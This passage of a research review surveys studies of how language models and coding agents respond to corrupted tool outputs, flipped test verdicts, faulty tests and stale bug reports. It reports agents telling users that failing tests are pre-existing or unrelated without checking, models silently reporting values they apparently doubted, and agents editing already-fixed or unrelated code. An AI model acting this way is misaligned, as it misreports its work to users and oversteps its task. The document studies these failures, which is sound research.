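In *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) report a case where a model's progress depended on getting the right message. They took two real bugs from Python libraries, one in formatting file sizes and one in matching file names. In five runs for each bug, the model revised its own code for ten rounds, until it was stuck. The stuck programs passed 14% of the hidden tests for the file-size bug and 40% for the file-name bug.

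From there, continuing without feedback brought no improvement. Generic and mismatched messages didn't help either, although generic ones could change the code substantially. For the first bug, a message describing the actual error raised the pass rate to 47%. For the second, an error message helped in some runs and made the code worse in others, while an explanation of the underlying cause led to a complete fix in all five runs.

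Wu and colleagues warn that they chose these two bugs partly because feedback produced an informative contrast on them. The results show that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Their baseline also continued from the stuck program, so starting over might have avoided the problem without feedback.

A message from an unrelated problem is also a weak control, because it lacks even general advice about the task. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of programs that control robots, used a closer control, which was feedback written for another type of failure. This did about as well as feedback for the right type, with a difference of 0.8 points and a 95% interval from 6.3 points in one direction to 4.8 in the other. By contrast, the recovery rate with a contentless placebo was 29.8 points lower than with resampling. The model may have benefited from advice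 that suited the task, whether or not it diagnosed the failure. An experiment that compared only true and unrelated messages could not have shown whether the advice or the diagnosis helped.

### Hiding the results from large models

Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, tested larger, more recent models on an unusual task. Agrawal took 12 formal specifications for Verus, a prover for the Rust language, and weakened each by removing a requirement. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, had to find programs that satisfied the weakened specification but gave wrong answers. Such a program shows what the specification failed to rule out.

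The models succeeded in 59.0% of trials with three independent calls, but in only 27.1% when each new call included the previous program and real results from the compiler, prover and tests. A third condition kept the previous program and the same prompt but replaced every result with "[not evaluated]", and success rose to 49.3%. Of the 31.9-point gap between independent calls and real feedback, 22.2 points were therefore associated with the content of the feedback, and 9.7 with revising an earlier program instead of starting again.

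The advantage of independent calls is about what luck over repeated tries would produce. A single call succeeded 26.4% of the time, so by the earlier formula at least one of three would succeed 60% of the time. Real feedback eliminated that advantage, so the models were clearly responding to the feedback. It seems to have steered them towards correct programs, as it would in ordinary coding, even though the prompt still asked for wrong ones.

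Part of the gap arose because runs with real feedback produced more code that the tools couldn't parse. Automatic syntax repairs reduced the gap to 27.1 points. The effect did not recur in Agrawal's tests with two other proof languages, Dafny and Lean. The masked condition is still good evidence that feedback content can change what large models write, but this task can't show whether that content improves ordinary repairs.

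### From small models to current ones

İşcan limits the placebo findings to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than those in current coding agents. To use a failure message, a model has to work out which part of its program produced the wrong value. A very small model may be unable to do this however good the message is, while a larger one may do it easily.

Training matters at least as much as size. GPT-4o, a large 2024 model, solved 25.3% of Gehring and colleagues' competition problems with independent attempts and 24.3% with test results. Their much smaller model did gain from test results once it had been trained to use them. Even training on single attempts, with no test results in the conversation, helped their 70-billion-parameter model, which then solved 27.3% of the problems with independent attempts and 32.9% with test results. Current models have had far more training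 on code and tool use, so there is little reason to expect them to behave like 2024 models without such training.

The tasks also favour resampling. Rewriting one short function takes a few hundred tokens, but restarting a change to a large project may throw away hours of mostly sound work. Jha cites a contrasting result from *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examined failures in systems of several cooperating models. Interventions based on the symptoms repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 6.90% for rerunning without guidance. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), where models write rules for systems that operate under uncertainty, verifier feedback beat independent restarts by about 14 percentage points with the same cap on attempts. Some of that lead may have come from seeing the earlier rules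 rather than from the feedback, because a restart, unlike a placebo, removes both.

These experiments are harder to run on the strongest models because they leave few failures to study. On one benchmark, Jha's three models left 122, 46 and 13 failed programs, from the weakest model to the strongest. Current agents can also rerun tests or print intermediate values, which these experiments didn't allow. An agent that received a failure message from another problem could run the test again and discover the mistake. To learn whether an agent would trust bad feedback, an experimenter has to make the tool itself return false but plausible output.

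## What models do when outputs and verdicts are corrupted or inverted

False feedback comes in several forms, and each requires a different check to detect. Suppose a model has written the correct version of `second_largest`, which returns 3 for [5, 5, 3].

- The harness can alter an output value, for example by reporting that the program returned 4. Nothing in the message gives this away, so the model has to work out the answer itself or obtain it some other way.
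- The harness can flip the verdict, reporting "expected 3, got 3" and then "FAILED". A careful reading is enough here, because the evidence contradicts the verdict. If the message contains only "FAILED", the model has to go back to the specification.
- The harness can add a false explanation, such as a note that `sorted` puts values in descending order, so `[-2]` picks the wrong one. A model that knows Python can reject this, and one line of code would settle it.

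Most of the evidence concerns altered values. Flipped verdicts matter more for program repair, but researchers have barely studied them.

### How to build the probe

The experimenter starts with a real tool output and changes only the answer in it. If the layout or wording changed too, a model might reject the output because it looked odd, and the experiment would overstate how well models detect wrong answers. The errors should also vary in size and plausibility, because accepting a number that is 1% too high is very different from accepting a negative length.

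The experiment also needs a condition in which the tool's output is correct, because a model that rejected every tool output would score perfectly on corrupted outputs but be useless in practice. Finally, the experimenter has to measure how well the model does without the tool. Otherwise, a wrong answer might only mean that the problem was too hard.

There are two ways to take that last measurement. Yang and colleagues, who defined the adoption and override rates discussed earlier, used a separate prompt that offered no tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, kept the prompt and the tool but removed the information from the tool's replies, so that only the content of the reply differed between conditions. In a small pilot, they gave Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, school mathematics problems and a calculator. It solved 83% with correct results, 52% with no results and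 14% with corrupted ones. The 52% baseline shows that corrupted results were much worse for the model than no results, which the drop from 83% to 14% could not show by itself.

The experimenter also has to decide whether a second call repeats the error, because temporary and permanent corruption can give very different results. In a web-search version of the test, Zhang and colleagues scored the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct search results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 when every search returned misleading text. It scored 39.1 when only the early results were misleading and later searches worked normally.

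Two runs of the same agent soon diverge by chance, which complicates experiments on long runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, recommend freezing a run partway through, altering only the history that the agent sees, and letting it continue. They also recommend measuring whether a restored run matches the original when nothing has changed, because an experimenter could otherwise mistake an imperfect restart for an effect of the false feedback. In one such check, all 24 cases matched the live run once they had restored the position of a random-number stream.

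When feedback combines a verdict with other information, an experiment needs separate conditions to test each part. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a code reviewer that returns a verdict, a diagnosis of the bug and a small program that generates a failing input. The experiment left out the diagnosis in one condition and the failing input in another, but always showed the verdict because it also determined when the loop stopped. To test flipped verdicts, an experimenter would first have to separate the verdict shown to the model from the one that stops the loop.

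*TREAT* (2025) tests how false explanations affect a model's reading of code. It uses a benchmark called CodeCrash, in which the model predicts a program's output. Some versions of each program contain comments or print statements that contradict the code, and others come with a plausible but wrong hint about the output. The program still behaves as before, so any change in the model's accuracy comes from the misleading text. The same method could test how false explanations of failed tests affect a model that is repairing a program.

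### Wrong numbers from a code executor

*Tools Fail* (June 2024) was an early study of whether models detect tools that fail silently, such as a calculator that returns a wrong number with no error message. Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test in September 2026, with 14 models and three tools: web search, another language model and a code executor.

For the code executor they wrote 300 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of six operations: addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The model writes Python code, the harness runs it, and the model reports a number to three decimal places. If the code runs successfully, the harness replaces every number o in the output with a corrupted number o′:

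o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

The percentage p sets the size of the error. In the small-error condition, p ranges from 1 to 100, with half the draws below 10. In the large-error condition, it ranges from 101 to 10,000. The factor s is 1 or −1, so half the errors reverse the sign. The harness divides about as often as it multiplies. Code that crashes returns its real error message.

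One sample problem asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. If p were 20, r would be 1.2 and the model would receive 8.456 or 5.872, with either sign. If p were 1,000, it would receive 77.515 or 0.641, again with either sign. A model can rule out 8.456 by rough calculation, because 2.5 to the power 8 is about 1,526, far more than 637.1. An error of 1% would give 7.117, which is much harder to reject.

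The factor stays the same for every call on a problem, so running the same code again returns the same wrong number. But a model can easily expose the fault by running a program whose correct output it already knows. If r is 1.2, the sign doesn't change and the harness multiplies, a program that prints 1 returns 1.2, and dividing the earlier result by 1.2 recovers the right answer. The harness also leaves words unchanged, so a model would get the real output of a program that tested a candidate answer and printed only "True" or "False".

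When the tool's output contained small errors, the models gave a corrupted value as their final answer in 35.5% of runs on average. On problems they could solve without the tool, the rate was 33.5%. The two rates are close because the models could solve most of the problems without it.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Adoption, small errors | Override, small errors | Adoption, large errors |
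|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with thinking | 91.1% | 19.2% | 17.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 42.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 49.1% | 40.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 59.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 54.7% |
| Average of all 14 models | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% |

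Arithmetic ability doesn't explain why the models differ so much. Muse Glimmer and GPT-5.4 nano solve almost the same share of problems on their own, yet nano adopted corrupted values 12 times as often. Larger models weren't always safer either, since GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more small errors than its 20-billion-parameter version (54.6%). Reasoning before answering cut adoption of small errors from 37.9% to 19.2% for Qwen3-235B, and from 52.2% to 39.4% for Qwen3-30B.

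Six of the models also ran with an executor that returned correct results. They averaged 99.8%, compared with about 86% without it, so refusing to use the tool would have lowered their average by about 14 points.

### Which errors the models accepted

Reversing the sign reduced adoption much more than increasing the size of the error. When errors were small, models adopted 56.3% of the values with the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. Moving from small errors to large ones lowered adoption by only 11 percentage points. Gemini 3.7 Flash never adopted a small error with the wrong sign, while GPT-5.4 nano did so 43.8% of the time.

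Adoption also varied by operation, from 13.0% for addition and 15.8% for remainders to 48.0% for powers and 57.1% for logarithms. The rates rose roughly with the difficulty of checking the answers by hand. For powers, eight of the 14 models had adoption rates between 45% and 50%. A positive number raised to a power is always positive, so these models may have accepted nearly every positive value and rejected the negative ones. For logarithms, however, GPT-OSS-120B adopted the corrupted value in every run, even though all the correct answers were positive and about half the corrupted ones were negative.

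Some of this adoption was reasonable by the standard for overreliance set out earlier. Python almost never gets a logarithm wrong, so a model that has estimated 7.05 and sees 7.117 has good reason to suspect its own arithmetic. The prompt also told the models to use the tool and did not warn them that it might fail. But a reversed sign is often visible without calculation, so the 14.7% is stronger evidence of overreliance than the 56.3%.

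Adoption rates can also understate the damage, because a model that rejects the corrupted value may still not find the correct one. Yang and colleagues repeated the small-error test on 100 of the problems with a limit of 300 generated tokens per turn. Gemma-4-31B adopted the corrupted value on 28 problems and answered only 17 correctly, although it solved 83.4% of the full set without the tool. On the other 55, it gave a number that was neither the corrupted value nor the correct answer. The token limit probably left it little room to work out the answer itself, so the shortfall may be smaller in normal use.

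Harder tasks gave mixed results. On 871 word problems with awkward numbers, seven models adopted 21.5% of the corrupted values, even though every error kept the correct sign. The rate for similar errors in bare arithmetic was 56.3%. A story about prices or distances may make a wrong result easier to spot. In another test, six models had to look up a literary fact and use it in a calculation. They got more than 98% of the answers right with working tools, but only 20% to 26% when both the lookup and the calculation returned errors.

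The code-executor test did not include any developer's largest model. Yang and colleagues did test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 web-search questions. Each model adopted roughly half of the planted false answers, and 33% to 40% on questions it had answered correctly without searching. The models may be misled less often about arithmetic, which they can redo themselves.

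### Noticing a conflict and reporting the wrong number anyway

A model might adopt a wrong number because it doesn't detect the error. To test this, Yang and colleagues first compared how often models called tools when the returns were correct and when they were corrupted. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when the returns were corrupted, which suggests that something in the output prompted another attempt. Repeating the calculation could only produce the same wrong number, because the harness applied the same factor each time.

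In most runs where two Qwen3 models gave a corrupted final answer, their reasoning had mentioned the correct value. The researchers had another model read the reasoning attached to the final response in these runs. For Qwen3-235B with thinking, 96.0% of 173 runs mentioned a conflict involving the tool's return, and 64.2% mentioned the correct value. For Qwen3-30B with thinking, the figures were 87.9% and 73.0% of 355 runs.

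The "conflict" label includes remarks about rounding or formatting, and a model could mention the correct value without believing it. The sample contains only runs in which the model adopted the return, so it doesn't show how often models that noticed a conflict rejected the return. Qwen3-235B adopted fewer than one in five small errors, and it may have noticed and rejected many of the others.

The results differed for other models. The reasoning of GPT-5.4 nano mentioned a conflict in 13.8% of adopting runs, and that of GPT-5.4 mini in 4.1%. But OpenAI supplies only summaries of these models' reasoning, which could leave out a passing doubt, whereas the Qwen models' reasoning is available in full. Only eight runs of the two Gemini models had readable summaries.

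Models rarely told the user about any doubts. The published counts for the code executor add up to 119 warnings in 7,520 adopting runs, or 1.6%, and 74 of those warnings came from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Qwen3-30B with thinking gave none in its 355 small-error runs. This silence is harder to excuse than the adoption itself. A model that can't decide between 7.047 and 8.456 may reasonably choose either, but it loses nothing by telling the user that the two values disagree. The required format left room for a caveat above the final answer line.

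Yang and colleagues also found that the models' activations, or internal numerical states, differed between corrupted and correct tool returns even when the models accepted both. They trained a simple classifier on activations from three models just after the first tool return. It distinguished runs in which the model accepted a corrupted value from runs in which it accepted a correct one, scoring between 0.993 and 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference may be little more than a record that a number looked unusual, and the classifier's success doesn't show that the models could have used this information to find the right answer.

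### The same number from a tool, a user or a context header

Yang and colleagues tested whether six models simply believe whatever appears in their context. They delivered the corrupted content as a tool return, as information from the user, or under the heading "Context:". For the small arithmetic errors, the results differed greatly between the three delivery methods.

| How the number arrived | Adoption rate | Override rate |
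|---|---|---|
| Returned by the code executor | 40.2% | 39.4% |
| Stated by the user | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Under a context header | 3.8% | 1.5% |

Web search showed no such gap. The same six models adopted 75.4% of the false answers from the search tool, 77.4% of those from the user and 82.7% of those under the context header. Any extra trust in tools seems specific to the code executor, and it may not be trust.

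The conditions differed in more than the source of the number. In the executor condition, the model had instructions to use the tool, and it wrote the code that produced the number. In the user and context conditions, it could not call the tool. In the search version, those two conditions also used the system prompt from the no-tool test. If the arithmetic version did the same, the model had instructions to solve the problem itself, which would explain much of the gap. A fairer comparison would give the model an executor and the same instructions in every condition, and vary only the source of the first number.

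However, the models don't seem to have ignored the user's numbers. When those numbers were correct, accuracy was only about 3 points lower than with a working tool, which puts it near 97%. On their own, the models averaged about 86%. They therefore seem to have benefited from correct numbers while rejecting nearly all the wrong ones, perhaps by working out the answer first and then comparing. If so, they could also have checked the numbers the executor returned from their own code, but they did so less often.

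### Flipped verdicts

All of this concerns arithmetic done with code, where the model answers with a number. In program repair, the model writes a program and the feedback is a verdict on that program, so the arithmetic rates can't show how many correct programs a coding agent would abandon after false failures. No published study seems to have tested this directly by reversing "pass" and "fail" in the text that a capable coding model reads, then measuring how many correct programs it breaks and how many incorrect ones it leaves alone.

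In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, researchers flipped verdicts during training. In one version of the experiment, each test result, pass or fail, had the same probability of being reversed. In another, the noise corrupted either a whole batch of results or none of it. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), noise of up to 15% did little damage. This fits the rule given earlier, since a 15% rate for both errors leaves J, or 1 − a − b, at 0.7. But the flips were random, unlike the errors of a faulty test, and they went into the reward, not into text that the model reads.

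The closest test of verdicts as text, *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), used six very small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan showed each model a wrong tool call, followed in different versions of the conversation by an error message, a report of success or a neutral acknowledgement, and measured how likely the model was to repeat the call. A model that used the verdict should be less likely to repeat the call after an error than after a success.

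Only the smallest model clearly behaved this way, and the effect was slight. In three of the others, the error message made repetition more likely than the success message did, and the remaining two showed no clear difference. Gumaan suggests that an error message repeats the tool's name and arguments, which makes the model more likely to copy them. Having the failed call in the conversation mattered far more than what followed it. The failed call was never the model's most likely output before the attempt, but it was in 19% of cases after the error message.

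Gumaan also tested three of the models on program repair, comparing real Python error messages with neutral messages but not with false reports of success. The error messages made the models slightly less likely to write the same program again, but this effect was much weaker than the tendency to copy. In SmolLM2-360M, the error message lowered the log-probability of the failed program by 0.67, while the program's presence in the conversation raised it by 71. Copying was weaker in the larger models of each family, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating to models of ordinary size. The useful part for current coding agents is the method of keeping the program fixed and changing only whether the next message reports success or failure.

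A full test would start with right and wrong programs and give each a true verdict in one condition and a flipped one in another. It would also vary the evidence. Take the correct `second_largest` and three versions of a false failure:

- "FAILED" with no details
- "FAILED" with the true values, "expected 3, got 3"
- "FAILED" with values altered to match, "expected 5, got 3"

A model that keeps its program only when shown the true values uses the evidence when it is available and relies on the verdict when it is not. If it breaks the program even when shown the true values, it is following the word "FAILED" over the evidence in the same message. If it keeps the program in the third version as well, it has probably gone back to the specification, or it may ignore failures altogether. Testing it on wrong programs with true failures would distinguish those two explanations.

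The test also needs a condition with no verdict, because models sometimes change correct programs anyway. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models edited already-repaired code in most runs. The harness must keep running after a program really passes, because stopping would reveal the true verdict.

Varying the share of flipped verdicts over a long session would show whether a model can learn how reliable its verifier is. If the model ignores verdicts, its final accuracy will stay level as the share rises from 0 to 100%. If it treats every verdict as correct, its accuracy will keep falling. A model that learns the verifier's reliability should do worst near 50%, where the verdicts carry no information, and recover towards 100%. To recover, it would need either enough programs of known quality or the chance to submit a check with a known answer. An experiment with only fully inverted verdicts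 could not distinguish a model that had learned the inversion from one that ignored verdicts and wrote good programs anyway.

### A model checker that sometimes reports impossible failures

Verifiers can also give false verdicts that no experimenter introduced. *Beyond QASecClaw* (Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen, 2026) studies how a model handles output from JBMC, a bounded model checker for Java. JBMC searches a program's possible runs, up to a set number of loop repetitions, for one that violates a stated condition, and reports such a run as a counterexample. Because JBMC uses simplified versions of Java's library code, some of its counterexamples cannot happen in a real run.

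On 111 tasks from a verification competition, JBMC reported 37 counterexamples to the condition under test. When replayed in real Java, 25 of them occurred and 12 did not, and all 12 involved text strings or library models. In eight further tasks, JBMC reported that the program had violated some other condition. In total, 20 of the 45 reported failures did not show a real violation of the condition under test.

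For 32 of these tasks, the researchers then asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small 2024 model, whether the stated condition held. The model could also leave a task unresolved. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Correct | Incorrect | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without feedback | 12.7 | 1 | 18.3 |
| Model with raw JBMC output | 22.0 | 7 | 3 |
| Fixed rule that replays counterexamples | 26 | 0 | 6 |

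The output helped the model reach more correct verdicts. It also led the model to give definite answers more often, and the share of those answers that were wrong rose from about 7% to 24%. The fixed rule accepted a counterexample only if it occurred in real Java and violated the right condition. This avoided every error but left six tasks undecided.

However, the rule used the outcome of the replay, which Al Mamun and colleagues didn't give the model. They gave it JBMC's raw result and a list of failed conditions. The comparison therefore shows that an independent check that takes little compute can prevent errors the model makes with the raw output alone, but not that the model overlooked evidence it had been given. Unreliable output can't explain all of those errors. The model gave seven wrong verdicts in every run and the rule left only six tasks undecided, so at least one wrong verdict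 per run was on a task where the rule had reached the correct answer.

The same model could also disregard sound evidence. In another experiment, it judged four real defects in each of three runs. The prompt included a valid counterexample for each defect, but the model declared the code safe in 11 of the 12 cases.

A third experiment tested whether the model could recognise misleading evidence. For each of 20 programs, the researchers prepared one valid counterexample and five misleading reports of success, such as a report on an old version of the program or one that left out the input that triggered the bug. The model accepted at most 3% of the misleading reports, but it also rejected between 70% and 100% of the valid counterexamples. With only the misleading reports, the researchers could not have told whether the model was judging carefully or rejecting nearly everything. In the responses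 that they inspected, the model had confused the quality of the evidence with the quality of the code, rejecting sound evidence of a bug because the program had a bug.

### Agents that recover from false failures, and agents that dismiss failures

Coding agents with more than one source of evidence can still solve a problem when faulty tests reject a correct program. *CP-Agent* (2026) describes a competitive programming agent that runs model-written tests and also checks solutions with a separate program. The study identified 19 cases in which faulty tests failed a correct program, then continued each from the same point with and without those tests. Fourteen succeeded either way and five failed either way, so the false failures did not prevent any solutions. In the 14 successful cases, the agent took an average of 5.64 more steps with the faulty tests. Nineteen cases are too few to rule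 out occasional harm, and an agent without the second check might have done worse.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss test failures. *FeatureArc* (2026) examines agents that add features to a program in successive stages and write their own tests. 367 stages ended with one of these tests failing. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or existed before its changes. It could have checked by running the same test on the code it started from, but did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

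Dismissing these failures was sometimes reasonable. Stages that ended with a failed test still passed the hidden tests for the new feature 45.2% of the time, close to the 50.4% for all stages, so the agents' own tests were poor evidence of whether the feature worked. But an agent doesn't know whether a failure is new unless it has run the test on the old code. In more than nine out of ten dismissals, the agent told the user that the failure was old or unrelated without checking this.

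## When the failing test is wrong

In the experiments with corrupted outputs, the harness misreported what the program had done. But a report can also be accurate when the test itself is wrong. For example, `second_largest` may correctly return 3 for [5, 5, 3] while the test expects 5. Similarly, someone may report a bug that the program doesn't have. Checking the harness won't reveal either mistake.

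### How often tests reject correct programs

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks taken from the change histories of real software projects. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 flawed tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 flawed, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so there may be more flawed tasks.

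Most of these flaws produce false failures. Some tests require implementation details that the task never mentions. Some task descriptions omit a requirement that the tests enforce, and others suggest behaviour that the tests reject. Low-coverage tests instead let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Subtracting these percentages leaves roughly 23% to 25% of tasks with flaws that can make a correct program fail. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable for similar reasons.

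SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark, has the same problem, even though experts screened every task before its release. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the reviewed tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

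The audits show how often tests from real projects fail correct code, but not how a model would respond, because models don't see the tests in these benchmarks. The response should depend on whether the test adds to the specification or contradicts it. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make a diagram tool read Python type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a working solution without that function stops with an import error. A model that saw the error could add the function and still meet the specification. It could not meet the specification and also pass the test that expects 5 for [5, 5, 3].

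### A correct program spoiled by the model's own test

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four 2024 models each write a program and ten tests for it. If any test failed, the model revised the program.

The task in HumanEval/135 is to find the largest index at which a list element is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o's first program was correct, but one of its tests expected 1 where the specification gives 4. Someone could easily make this mistake on a list such as [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] by stopping at the first drop instead of the last. Given the input, the expected output and its program's output, GPT-4o reinterpreted the problem to fit the test and made the program incorrect.

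In another condition, GPT-4o saw the test's input and the program's intermediate values, but not the expected output or whether the program had passed. It worked through the values, confirmed that the program behaved as the problem required, and kept it. The information from running the program was all correct, and the error was in the expected output, which GPT-4o had written itself.

The table gives the percentage of programs that passed an extended set of hidden tests for HumanEval, before revision and after one round.

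| Model | Before revision | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, with expected outputs | Own tests, intermediate values only | Correct tests, with expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 88.4 | 81.1 | 89.6 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 70.1 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 82.3 | 83.5 |

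Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost a net 13 correct programs out of 164 when it saw the expected outputs from its own tests, but only one when it saw just the verdict. Expected outputs from correct tests improved its score, so it could use this kind of detail, and it seems to have used wrong details too. A wrong expected output may do more harm than a bare "failed" because it gives the model a specific target, while "failed" sends it looking for a fault that isn't there. Llama 3 doesn't fit this explanation, since it did slightly worse with the verdict alone than with the expected outputs.

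These are net changes, which combine repaired programs with broken ones. In the intermediate-value condition, the model also had to decide for itself whether anything was wrong, whereas in the other conditions the harness prompted the model to revise only after a failure.

GPT-4o gave the right expected output 89.8% of the time on HumanEval, but one wrong value is enough to fail a correct program, and all ten values were right for only 59.2% of problems. If the errors were independent, only 34% of the suites would have been fully correct, so the wrong values cluster on particular problems. Increasing the number of tests per problem from ten to 20 lowered the share of fully correct suites to 48.2% and GPT-4o's score after revision with expected outputs from 84.1% to 83.5%.

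The formula for P(right | fail) shows why such tests do most harm on easy problems. Assuming a false-failure rate of roughly 41% and that 20% of wrong programs pass, a failed program would still be right with probability 0.79 if 87.8% of first programs were correct, as with GPT-4o here. On LiveCodeBench, where 46.0% of GPT-4o's first programs were correct, the same error rates would give 0.30. Chen and colleagues found that false failures outnumbered true ones on the basic problems, while a failure on the competition problems was more likely to reflect a real bug. GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench rose to 49.3% with verdicts from its own tests, though the other three models didn't improve.

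This could partly explain why researchers disagree about model-written tests. *CP-Agent* notes that extra tests were reported to be unhelpful in MapCoder but beneficial in AlphaCodium, both earlier competitive programming systems. *CP-Agent*'s own system, which combines extra tests with several other components, raised the share of problems solved from 25.8% to 48.5% on a benchmark where most first attempts fail.

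The system still reached a correct solution in 14 of the 19 false alarms described earlier, perhaps because it could check its work against a separate program, while GPT-4o had only its own test.

### False alarms from correction methods

How often a method flags correct programs is a surprisingly weak indicator of how much damage it does. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that repeatedly criticise and revise a program, using GPT-5.2 on 182 competition problems. It counted the problems on which each method gave corrective feedback on an already correct program.

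| Method | Problems with feedback on a correct program | Final programs correct |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | none | 62.7% |
| ConTested | 104.6 | 55.6% |
| TextGrad | 113.2 | 69.9% |
| ExeCRE | 14.0 | 72.8% |

The figures are averages over five runs. A score of 62.7% means that about 114 first programs were correct, so TextGrad, in which a language model reviews the program, seems to have criticised nearly all of the correct ones. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (50.4 problems, with about 50 correct first programs) and Llama 3.1 8B (30.0, with about 30). If a reviewer's false-failure rate, a, is close to 1, the likelihood ratio for a failure, a/(1 − b), can't be much below 1, whatever the value of b. Its criticism is therefore almost no reason to think that a program is wrong.

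Yet TextGrad raised GPT-5.2's score by 7.2 points. The model must have left most of the correct programs alone or changed them harmlessly, and repaired some of the wrong ones. ConTested, which revises programs and model-written tests together, flagged slightly fewer correct programs but lowered the score by 7.1 points. Dong and colleagues point out that the original ConTested relied on a stronger model or on people to correct the tests, so it may perform better than their version did.

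ExeCRE tries to discard bad tests before they reach the model. It generates ten simple, slow programs for the same problem, runs them on hundreds of random inputs, and estimates each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement among their outputs. The most reliable program supplies expected outputs for new tests, but only if its estimated reliability is at least 0.95. Otherwise the model gets only the public tests. With GPT-5.2, 88.5% of the programs that ExeCRE accepted were correct. The rest, about one in nine, could still produce wrong tests. Such programs can be accepted partly because programs from one model can agree on the same mistake.

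Small models can damage a correct program even when no test is wrong. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on HumanEval, using the benchmark's own tests in the revision loop. When the harness stoped as soon as a program passed, Llama 3.2 3B went from 76 solved problems to 93 over three rounds. When the model had to keep revising even programs that passed, it broke more programs than it repaired in each round, with net losses of 7, 9 and 13. After the three rounds, it had broken 33 of the 76 programs that were correct at the start (43%). Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model of the same size trained specially for code, broke 19 of 132 (14%). These counts come from single runs.

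Stopping early protects a correct program only if the program passes its tests. A wrong test keeps the loop running and gives the model a reason to change a correct program. On HumanEval, these models repaired only 4% to 24% of programs that ran but returned the wrong value, the most relevant kind of failure here. If revision fixes 24% of wrong programs and breaks 43% of correct ones, it is worthwhile only when the program is at least 64% likely to be wrong.

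### Reports of bugs that no longer exist

A bug report, like a failing test, can be wrong, for example when the bug has already been fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested this case with FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the correct fix already applied. Agents received the original bug report and should have left the code alone, although they could still add tests or comments. Agents using five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

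The models had good evidence that the bug was gone. The project was ready to run, and the latest entry in its history was the fix. Adding a passing test for the reported bug raised the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone from 65.0% to only 72.7%.

Unnecessary edits give someone more code to review and maintain, even when they don't break anything. GPT-5.4 labelled what Sonnet 4.6 had done in each run, and agreement with human labels was reasonable but imperfect. According to GPT-5.4's labels, Sonnet 4.6 changed code unrelated to the report in 87.1% of the runs with unnecessary edits, and made at least one change with no effect on behaviour in 47.1% of them.

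The instructions mattered a great deal. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

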